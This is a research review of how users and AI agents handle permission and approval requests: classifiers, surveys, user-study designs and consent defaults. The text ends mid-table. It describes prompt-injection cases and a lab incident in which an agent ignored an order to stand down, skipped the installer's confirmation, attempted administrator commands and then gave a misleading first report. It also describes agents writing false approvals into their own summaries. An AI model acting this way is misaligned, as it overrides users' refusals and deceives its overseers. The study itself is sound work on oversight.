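Auto mode is stricter than some users' previous settings. It suspends their broadest allow-rules while it is on, so someone who once allowed every Python command now has a classifier checking them. It is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do one of these things has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This means Anthropic overrides some approvals that users gave earlier, probably for their own good.

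#### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic supported the change partly with records from real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how much harm was done and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A 7 for harm meant something like deleting rows from a live business database.

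Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of that severity or worse that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 sessions in manual mode and 300 in auto mode, about six of every 10,000 manual sessions and seven of every 10,000 auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, which would reverse the result.

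Users also chose their own mode at the time, and Anthropic had advised them in March to keep careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. If they followed that advice, the manual sessions included more work on live systems, where serious harm is easier to cause. Some of the harm in those sessions may have occurred without an approval prompt, because broad allow-rules apply in Manual mode and auto mode suspends them. The comparison could then reflect the rules people had written months earlier rather than how carefully they read each request.

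The 6.3% and 2.4% are weak evidence about what would happen if the same person did the same work in both modes, and none of this evidence shows that auto mode is less safe. For someone who bypasses every prompt, auto mode is almost certainly an improvement.

Anthropic also benefits when Claude stops less often. The company says in its post that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models running for hours, and that Team and Enterprise customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes for review. Anthropic gave up some revenue when it stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's work. But it sells the agent, chose the default and ran or commissioned most of the tests that supported that choice.

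#### Willison's response

Simon Willison, a programmer who often writes about the security of AI agents, discusses automated review in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's. He thinks it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

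Prompt injection worries Willison more than accidental damage. Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, in tests by an outside company it hired, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, using a tool that steals the user's data. The command would look like an ordinary part of the job, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop it.

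A person reading an approval request for that command would have the same trouble. Willison would rather limit which data and tools an agent can reach, so that a mistaken approval does less damage no matter who gives it.

### What developers say they look at

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked software practitioners who work with agents how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. The permission questions went to the 107 survey respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission.

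In the survey, 73.0% of respondents reported fully understanding how agents behave, though 62.6% had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed to be doing. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The interviews probably drew out doubts that a tick-box question didn't. Several interviewees could follow the output but didn't know how the agent decided when to ask for permission.

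In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. Some people checked only one part of the request, such as the named file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). People who check only the title base their decision entirely on how its writer described the action.

Salerno and colleagues also asked what made people more or less willing to approve.

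| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| More likely to approve read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to approve in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to approve if the access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain system privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never give access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
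| Would never give full administrator access | 56.1% |

These rules are sensible, but applying them requires information that a request may not contain. To judge whether an action fits the task, the tenant in the lease example would need to see that the AI agent had added the letting agent's address without being asked. A read-only label would also reassure nearly everyone here, even when it is false.

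In another survey, developers who reviewed code carefully weren't noticeably more careful about approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. They found that 64% often did so for at least one type, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

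Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. Developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. A concrete list of changes may help people review, or careful people may just be more likely to read one.

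### Why a repeated "yes" may not be a preference

Some permission systems learn from a user's past answers and then answer new requests for the user. This makes sense only if the past answers show what the user wants.

Salerno and colleagues doubt that users' past approvals reliably show consent. Of their respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. A system that learned from either person would treat approvals given out of boredom or haste as consent, and would keep approving requests after the deadline had passed.

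Refusals are hard to interpret too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on with the job. He couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around his refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Products already offer different scopes of approval, such as once or always, and this would add similar options for refusals.

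Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful about prediction in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 people in the United States to "train" an imaginary personal assistant by answering 20 questions about which personal data it could share with a tool. The possible answers were always, yes this time, no this time and never. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

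People's answers were fairly consistent within a subject area, though less so where more was at stake. About 85% of participants gave all-or-nothing answers on entertainment and smart home data, compared with 32% to 44% on shopping, finance and travel. The researchers built a model that used each person's earlier answers and those of similar people to predict the "always" and "never" answers with 85.1% accuracy.

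That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because about 69% of the answers in the data were "always", so a program that approved everything would have been right that often. Without a person's earlier answers, the model was right only 66.9% of the time. Even with them, it approved about 15% of the sharing that people had said they would never allow. The researchers also left out every answer that applied only to the current request, and those were probably the decisions people felt least sure about.

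The disagreement with Salerno and colleagues is smaller than it appears. Participants in the 2025 study answered everything in about 18 minutes, with privacy questions beforehand and a warning on every request. They had little time to get tired and no work to finish. People can answer consistently in that setting and still gradually change their answers over months of real use.

People can also answer consistently and still share too much. At least once, 97.0% of participants shared data that the task didn't need. When people mistakenly thought such data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time, compared with about 38% when they recognised that it wasn't. Wu, Yang and colleagues take the 78.2% as a sign that many users believe an agent even when it is wrong. But the agent asked for the unneeded data in every version of the study, so some of those mistakes could have been the participants'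 own. Whatever caused the mistakes, an agent that can convince people it needs their data will probably get it.

### Where the records and the surveys disagree

Nearly half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read requests carefully, but this is their own account of what they do, and Anthropic thinks many of its users don't. The approval rate can't settle this because it only records what people clicked. Data on how long each prompt stayed on the screen would help, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

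The clearest conflict between what people say and what they allow is over sensitive data. Most respondents said they would never give an agent access to it, yet a large share of Claude Code users have a rule that allows any Python command. Without a separate barrier around the agent, a program running under such a rule can read any file the user can, including saved passwords. These rules have probably given agents access that some people would refuse if an agent asked for it directly.

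These are different samples, so nobody knows how many people do both. To find out, researchers would need to compare each person's stated limits with their settings file and ask about individual approvals soon after they happened. Survey respondents also volunteered, so they may have stronger views on permissions than most users.

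## Experiments in which people approve or refuse an agent's actions

Usage records don't show which requests a careful user should have refused. In an experiment, researchers write the requests themselves, so they can measure the share of bad requests that people refuse as well as the overall approval rate.

### More facts in the request

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in one supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks the user for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it would break the user's rule.

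*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used cases like this to compare four versions of an approval request. The plainest gives a short description of the action. In the invoice case, the reviewer would have to decide knowing only that the agent wants to send a report to the auditor.

The next version adds the exact values the agent will pass to the tool, such as the file name and the address. These would expose a wrong recipient, but they don't help with the invoices, because the recipient and the file name are both fine.

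A longer version adds the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent has done. One entry records that the agent selected raw rows. The reviewer can catch the problem, but only by finding that entry, connecting it to the attached file and comparing it with the instruction.

The last version is the researchers' own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It contains the same facts as the log, arranged around the decision. The user's instruction is at the top, word for word. Below it, the file's history sits beside a card showing the exact tool, file and recipient. A statement just above the buttons connects the history to the action: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and the proposed email would send that file to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries behind the statement. The ledger includes no verdict on whether the action is a violation,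 because that would add a fact and make the comparison with the log unfair.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to act as reviewers, with 20 for each version. Each made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the requests were harmless and half broke the user's rules.

| Version of the request | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
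|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact values added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger (same facts as the log) | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the short description, and adding facts accounted for 22.5 of those points. The short description left those facts out, just as the model's cheerful summary of the lease email left out facts.

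The comparison between the log and the ledger is closer to a test of framing alone, because both present the same facts in different arrangements. Unsafe approvals were 32.5% with the log and 24.2% with the ledger. After adjusting for the person, the task and the order of the requests, Hossain and colleagues estimated that unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger (95% credible interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). The ledger may have helped a fair amount, but the data are also consistent with no effect. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance or report whether they randomized who saw which version.

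People using the ledger also refused more harmless requests than people who saw the short description. This is a good trade when harmless and unsafe requests are evenly split, but it might not be in ordinary use. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people refused each kind as often as they did in the study, switching from the short description to the ledger would block about three more unsafe requests and about 58 more harmless ones. The real numbers would be different, because people who rarely see unsafe requests will probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

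The ledger had no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each version. There were too few of these cases to be sure, but the researchers suspect that one sentence can't explain a chain that runs through several files.

#### Where the ledger's sentence comes from

Every statement about consequences in the user study was correct, but a working product would have to produce these statements itself. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and ignores the agent's account of them. When the agent makes a new file, the monitor attaches the history of every input to it, even if the agent may have copied only part of an input. It then compares the pending action with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that some of the history is missing.

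In a test on 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It flagged 95.0% of the violations visible in the call itself and 86.2% of those like the invoice case. When the researchers hid part of the agent's activity from the monitor, the rate for violations like the invoice case fell to 63.8%.

If the monitor misses a violation, the ledger could show the reviewer a reassuring, well-organised but wrong account of what will happen. Nobody has tested how people respond to that. The researchers call for a study with deliberately false summaries, because people who have learned to rely on the summary above the buttons may stop opening the log.

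### Dangerous prompts late in a session

Participants in the ledger study only reviewed requests, and half of the requests were bad. The experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 was closer to normal use. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

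The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused, which leaves 110 that got past both. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation probably explains the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to swap in the dangerous command. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were those who had clicked through quickly from the start, that difference between testers would account for part of the decline.

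The testers could probably tell that nothing real was at stake. They weren't working on their own code, and approving the command never ran anything dangerous. Someone who would protect their own files might reasonably click "yes" in a borrowed test environment to finish the job, which would make 13.6% too low an estimate for people at work. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. A command disguised as part of the job should be harder to catch.

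Given a short description, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of the testers in the ledger study. The two studies used different commands and people, so the gap has no single explanation. But someone who finds a bad request about half the time has a reason to keep looking, while the testers had gone through a whole series of prompts that contained none.

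Anthropic didn't vary the wording of its prompts, so the experiment can't show whether better wording would have improved the results. The post also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers refused, or whether the altered prompt still included a description written by the model. The description matters for framing because showing testers a dangerous command labeled "Run the test suite" is a different test from showing them the command alone.

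### Standing rules instead of single approvals

If people stop reading approval prompts by the fiftieth, one remedy is to let them decide in advance. Yan compared that arrangement with two others in August 2026, using 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each participant supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of 18 actions, from clearing the inbox to tidying up travel plans. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget.

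One group allowed or denied every action. For another, a model had sorted the actions before the study began, letting eight run and sending ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information). Yan did not preselect any option. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran without a prompt.

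All three groups saw the same plain description of each action. The descriptions didn't mention whether the user had asked for the action, so participants had to remember the task.

People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, people with a reviewing model blocked 53.9%, and people with rules blocked about 40%. After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with a reviewing model. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Necessary actions nearly always went ahead in every group, so the difference doesn't come from one group refusing everything.

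#### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Most people with rules were therefore still approving actions one at a time, and they approved more of the overreach than anyone else.

| Overreach action | Approved by people who decided every action | Approved when a model sent it to the user | Approved when the user's own "ask" rule applied |
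|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

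Part of this pattern could come from who saw the prompts. People who had chosen "never" for private information didn't get the request to read private messages, so the more willing people were left to answer it. But this can't explain the whole result, because 60% of all overreach actions went ahead in the group with rules, even counting those that a "never" rule blocked, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action.

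People who had set the rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk. They could also have seen a prompt triggered by their own rule as a sign that the system was working as intended, and so been inclined to approve it. Neither idea can be tested with Yan's data, because the three arrangements differ in several ways at once.

People also changed their minds once the agent proposed a specific action. Before the task, participants said what they would want the assistant to do in eight short examples. In 56 cases, someone who had said "never" to an example later set "ask" for its category and then met the matching overreach action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. The clearest case is private information, where 23 of 35 people chose "ask" even though every action in the category was overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked nothing legitimate. They couldn't have known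 this when they set the rule, and "ask" must have looked like the careful choice.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport, probably because it seemed helpful, and some participants might have wanted the travel insurance. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the person was glad of it. That standard is sensible for judging an agent but less certain for judging a user. When the airport call is excluded, people who decided every action approved 32% of the overreach and people with "ask" rules approved 61%, so the order of the groups stays the same.

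All three groups reported high control over the assistant, with no reliable difference between them. On cookie banners, people felt slightly more in control when one of the answers was hidden behind "Manage options". A vendor that measures only how users feel about its permission settings could therefore conclude that a weaker design works just as well.

#### Later recruits and saved time

Yan first assigned people to groups at random. The group with rules ended up small, so Yan assigned all later recruits to it, and they could have differed from the earlier ones. The gap between rules and approving every action was 20.1 points with the later recruits and 25.0 without them, so they don't seem to have produced the result. However, the randomised sample had only 16 people with rules, and the interval for its gap ran from 9.8 to 40.2.

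Rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time because setting them up also took time. The saving should grow over months of use. The risk should grow too if people keep approving whatever their "ask" rules send back to them. A scripted day that takes about 11 minutes can't show how that would develop.

### Checks in the middle of a task

Yan's assistant asked for approval just before each action. Many agents that operate a computer screen instead work through a long task before showing the user the result. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied whether stopping partway to let the user check would save time.

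The researchers began by watching eight people supervise real agents. When the result was wrong, people usually reviewed the agent's steps from the beginning, corrected the first mistake and had the agent redo everything after it. An early mistake therefore wastes far more work than a late one, but each extra check takes the user's time.

The researchers built a model that places checks to minimise the expected total time, based on the chance that each step is right and the time needed to confirm, to find a mistake and to redo a step. Their shopping task roughly illustrates this. It has eight steps of 20 seconds each, and the agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time. The chance of at least one mistake in the first four steps is 1 − 0.875⁴, or about 41%. If the user checks only at the end, such a mistake also wastes the last four steps, which take 80 seconds. A check at the halfway point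 therefore saves about 33 seconds on average (0.41 × 80), and is worth having if it takes the user less time than that.

Forty-eight people from a university then supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Each check also took 38% less time, since it covered only the latest steps.

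The gain depended on where the mistake was. Checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle. When the mistake came late, checks increased the time taken by 4.5%. The researchers planted a mistake in six of each person's seven trials. The benefit should shrink as agents improve, because when an agent makes no mistake, an extra check only takes up time.

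The experiment measured speed, and its mistakes were harmless, such as failing to replace an item that was out of stock. Repeating a few steps could undo any of them, but nothing can undo sending the lease email. Because sending it takes only a second, a scheduler based only on time might place its check after the email has gone. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is, but they didn't test them.

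Without planned checks, people have to watch the agent and decide when to step in. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. Watching the agent was hard work. Eight participants described switching between its written plan and its live actions, and they often missed what it did. OpenAI's Operator asked them before placing an order, but by then it had already chosen between several valid options without asking, which frustrated them.

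### "Always allow" within a boundary

If a user clicks "always allow" when an agent asks to search a folder of sales documents, the agent may later be able to search the whole computer with the same tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called ConLeash that offers narrower permissions, such as always allowing searches within the sales folder.

ConLeash sits between the agent and its tools. It classifies each call by the data's source, destination and sensitivity, and by what the call does, such as reading or deleting. Once a user has approved a boundary, calls inside it run without a prompt. A call that exceeds it in any of these respects triggers a new request.

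Sixteen people compared ConLeash with an ordinary prompt that offered "allow", "deny" and "always allow" for the whole tool. They worked through six recorded tasks, three with each interface. In four of the six, the agent started with the user's request and then went beyond it. For example, it emailed a project update to the right people and then sent confidential revenue figures to outside contractors.

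Participants chose a bounded "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and an unlimited "always allow" in 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls run without asking because an earlier approval covered them. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. Participants were also more confident that later actions would stay within what they intended, with a median rating of 5 out of 5, compared with 3 for the ordinary prompt.

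Some of the increase may come from the menu. ConLeash offered "always allow" with more than one scope, while the ordinary prompt offered it once, so even someone clicking at random would have chosen it more often with ConLeash. Participants may also have been more careful than usual because a researcher was moderating the session on a video call. Before the study, 13 of the 16 said they used "always allow" just to stop prompts from appearing, but they rarely did so during the study.

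The results don't include the number of excessive actions people refused with each interface. Li and colleagues argue that bounded approvals are safer because a new request appears when the agent crosses the boundary. The program does issue that request, but whether it protects people depends on how they answer, and people in Yan's experiment approved most of the overreaching actions that "ask" rules referred to them.

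ConLeash can also enforce a prohibition in the user's own words, such as never sending a tax form to anyone. Each of the 16 participants wrote three such prohibitions, and ConLeash turned 45 of the 48 into working rules. The other three were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". These rules block an action outright, so they avoid the weakness of "ask". But the participants wrote them for tasks in which they had already been told what to protect. Yan's participants had to choose without that help, and few chose "never".

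In ConLeash, a language model does the classifying, but fixed rules determine the final decision. The model therefore has some influence over which boundaries the user can choose from and when a new request appears, although the agent doesn't write the options.

### How the cookie predictions did

None of these agent experiments tested defaults, for which the cookie experiments gave the strongest evidence. Yan preselected nothing, and the other studies didn't vary a preselected answer or add an extra click to refusing. *Designing Consent*, a study of how banner design affects data sharing, found again that putting some options behind extra clicks shifts people towards the ones that are easier to reach. Many people also dismissed the banner without choosing, in which case the default applies.

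The results on granularity are fairly consistent with those from consent banners, where website visitors rarely adjusted individual boxes and mostly used whichever complete answer was one click away. ConLeash put narrow permissions one click away, and people used them. Yan asked people to decide on a whole category without showing them an example, and they mostly put off the decision. The prediction about ticked boxes remains untested because nobody has shown people the same plan with its boxes ticked and unticked.

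The label "Accept to be tracked" raised refusals in one experiment, which suggests that naming an unexpected consequence in a label should also lower approvals of an agent's actions. The ledger's statement served much the same purpose, and unsafe approvals were lower with it, but by an uncertain amount. Visitors in the cookie studies ignored long lists of companies on banners, whereas volunteers in the ledger study spent more than twice as long on a request when it contained a log, and understood more. But reviewing requests was the volunteers' whole task, and a developer who has already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon may ignore the log too.

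### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that has people answer an agent's approval requests and varies only the button wording, the preselected answer or the agent's stated reason. Yan lists varying the wording as future work.

Several studies come close to testing how the framing of a request affects people's decisions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compared requests with and without the agent's own text, but used language models and scripted rules as the approvers. *Are You Sure?* (2026) varied how strongly 303 people were warned about a compromised agent, which is different from changing the request itself. Wu and colleagues changed which data the agent asked for but kept the form of the question the same.

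*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested preselection on AI agents instead of people. Preselecting a product made the odds of an agent choosing it 8.7 times as high. Agents set to reason more kept the preselected option somewhat less often (86% against 92%). This suggests that defaults might still affect approvals when a reviewer agent handles them, though choosing a product is very different from judging a risky command.

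The missing experiment could borrow Anthropic's method. Participants would use an agent for a job long enough to produce dozens of prompts. Nearly all the requests would be harmless, and one, at a random point, would be for an action the participant hadn't authorised. Chance would decide three things about every request a person saw:

- whether the button says "Send" or names the consequence, as in "Send my bank details to both"
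- whether "Yes" or "No" is preselected
- whether the agent adds a reason, such as keeping the move-in date

Every version would have to include the exact action and its consequences. Otherwise the label with the bank details would add a fact as well as change the wording, and the experiment would repeat the first half of the ledger study. The reasons should be equally believable for harmless and unauthorised actions, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will usually believe it has a good reason for its action.

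Participants also need a stake in the outcome, such as a bonus that shrinks if they approve an unauthorised action or refuse a step the job needs. The main results would be the shares of unauthorised actions and of harmless requests that they refuse, reported separately. Recording how long each prompt stays on the screen would help to show whether a framing works by getting people to read the request or by letting them decide without reading it.

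An experiment like this could test all three changes on the same people, because half of them would see each version of each feature. If the catch rate starts at 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, a study would need about 530 people in each half to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that one change raises it to 20%. That is about 1,060 people in total, almost exactly the number Anthropic hired.

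Detecting a small effect would take many more people. If a new label changed the catch rate by only 1.4 percentage points, the average effect in the government nudge trials, the experiment would need nearly 20,000 participants. Few university groups could pay for that many. The companies that sell agents already show approval requests to more people than that, and they can change the wording whenever they like.

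## How the text an agent reads can change the request it makes

Text that an agent reads can change whether it asks for approval and what it says in the request. Researchers have shown this in experiments and in at least one real incident, but nobody has measured how often it happens in everyday use.

Text an agent reads can change the request it makes because the same model handles both. It reads the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's messages and any web pages. It also chooses the next action, decides whether to ask the user a question and describes the action to the user. Vendors label these sources and train models to give some priority over others, but models still can't separate them reliably. OpenAI warns developers using its models to operate a browser that page content can influence the model, and advises them to ask for approval before making changes. If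 the model also writes the approval request, the page can influence that too.

Suppose that in the lease example the letting agent's website says "Please copy our office into all correspondence". This is an ordinary sentence with no trick in it, and it could affect the request in three ways:

- The AI agent doesn't ask. It takes the sentence as settling the matter and emails the lease to both addresses.
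- It asks but describes the action wrongly: "Shall I send the lease to your landlord?"
- It describes the action truthfully but with a slant: "The letting agent asks for a copy of all correspondence. Shall I send the lease to both?" This leaves out that the tenant wanted it to go only to the landlord.

A host application that requires approval for every email would prevent the first outcome but not the other two.

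### Instructions from vendors and developers

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company trained a single policy on when to ask for confirmation into its computer-use models until March 2026. The policy is now text in the model's instructions, and OpenAI trains the model to follow whatever policy they contain. OpenAI sets the rules for high-risk actions, and developers who build on the model can write their own confirmation policy. OpenAI said users might get a similar option but didn't launch one.

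On OpenAI's tests of whether the model asks for approval, GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 for both financial transactions and high-stakes messages, and 0.94 for other confirmations. GPT-5.2 had the same scores, so moving the policy doesn't seem to have made the model less reliable at asking. The tests don't measure how accurately it described the actions.

A developer can change when an agent asks for approval by editing a few sentences. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) measured the effect of changing one sentence in the instructions given to two small open-weight models. The models worked through simulated record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, in which a hidden ledger recorded which actions needed approval. Chu replaced "Some actions need approval." with "Only actions that the rules or the user's request say need approval require it."

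| Episodes (of 1,920) in which the agent asked about | Original sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| An action that needed no approval | 278 | 112 |
| An action that needed approval | 1,030 | 1,015 |

The new sentence removed more than half of the unnecessary requests and almost none of the necessary ones. In a repeat on 60 new task designs, the number of necessary requests again barely changed (2,205 and 2,199 of 3,840 episodes). The change would be a very easy way to help users who stop reading after too many prompts.

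The new sentence worked, but it was tested only on tasks where it was true, because the rules or the user's request named every action that needed approval. Real users rarely write down everything they would want to be asked about. The tenant never said "ask before you copy in anyone else", so an agent given the new sentence might not ask. Chu acknowledges this risk but did not test it.

The user's wording also matters. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), some requests included a claim about a record that the agent could check. When a search result proved the claim false, agents went ahead in under a third of runs if the user had stated it and in about two-thirds if the user hadn't. Saying why an action should be safe apparently gave the agents something to check.

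### Approvals that the agent invents in its own notes

Agents also read text they wrote themselves. When a long task fills the model's memory, many agents write a summary, discard most of the history and continue from the summary. Claude Code and Codex both do this automatically, and often only the model reads the summary.

Chu found summaries that recorded permission the agent didn't have. In one task, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and then withdrew his approval, but the summary said he had approved it on condition that a maintenance window was open. When Chu ran the rest of the task four times from that summary, the agent renamed the folder in two runs. After Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the agent didn't rename the folder in any run.

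Across 30 summaries with false approvals, each run four times, the same replacement cut unauthorised actions from 24 of 120 runs to 7. In a later set, they fell from 17 of 48 runs to 11. The size of the effect is uncertain because Chu decided to pool the first 30 summaries only after seeing the results, and all of the improvement in that group came from one model on four task designs.

Some summaries had the opposite error, an invented requirement to ask for the user's approval. Removing this requirement sharply reduced unnecessary requests in the tasks Chu used to develop the study, but a planned test on new tasks found no clear effect.

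### A forwarded article and the word "continué"

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a University of Cincinnati research lab. The lab's main agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and could run any command on its machine. A second agent, based on Claude, reviewed the main agent's work.

The head of the lab asked both agents about a new software tool. The main agent recommended "immediate installation", but the reviewing agent objected, and the head of the lab decided to wait. The reviewing agent told the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the message.

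Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. The thread, written for human developers, praised the tool as useful and easy to install. He then asked, "Any insights from today?" The agent correctly pointed out a configuration problem in the lab's system and presented the tool as the solution. He replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started the installation in the same turn.

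That message had the form of an approval request but left no time for an answer. The installer then asked for confirmation, and the agent reran it with an option that skips that step. This added 107 components and overwrote the list of the agent's existing skills. The agent then installed a package for the whole machine and tried a command that needed administrator rights, which the system blocked. After 12 minutes, the head of the lab noticed and told it to stop. The reviewing agent found and removed the machine-wide package the next day, but the other damage was not discovered until a fuller inspection days later.

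This case shows that a deployed agent can, without an attacker, turn material it received for discussion into a recommendation, treat an ambiguous word as consent and act against an earlier refusal. A single case can't establish how often this happens, or even that the thread caused the agent's actions. The agent already favored installing the tool before it saw the thread. Its instructions were to ask about anything uncertain but also to "be resourceful before asking", and no enforced rule covered installing software. Cuadros and Maiga acknowledge these limits. Cuadros also built the system and took part in the conversation, though the timeline relies mainly on system logs.

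The agent's own accounts of the incident are weak evidence. It first reported a technical failure caused by a missing component. In a later structured debrief, it described a policy violation and said the tool's benefits had seemed to outweigh the order to stand down. Someone who read only the first report would have thought the remaining problem was an unfinished installation.

### Agents that answer consent requests themselves

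Pre-ticked boxes and hidden options to refuse also work on agents, and the user may never see them. In *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), three models accepted all cookies in 28 of 30 trials when a cookie banner blocked the page. None opened the detailed settings on any banner, but all three rejected a banner with crude, high-pressure wording.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested six agents on 16 manipulative designs. On one page, a consent box for sharing information was already ticked. All four agents built from general-purpose models left it ticked, though two had noticed it. One reasoned that the box was already checked, so it didn't need to do anything. The two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Claude's computer-use agent, stopped and asked the user. Their developers had designed them to pause before sensitive actions, which suggests that the agent's design mattered as much as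 the page's.

These were 2025 models, and newer ones still have trouble with permission pop-ups. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) inserted Android-style permission requests into 67 phone tasks. For example, while an agent was setting an alarm, the clock app might request the microphone so the user could stop alarms by voice. If the task didn't require a permission, the researchers counted it as unneeded and expected the agent to deny it or leave the decision to the user. They also tried adding a sentence to the agent's instructions that told it to ask itself whether the task required the permission.

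| Model | Unneeded permissions granted | With the added sentence | Needed permissions granted | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
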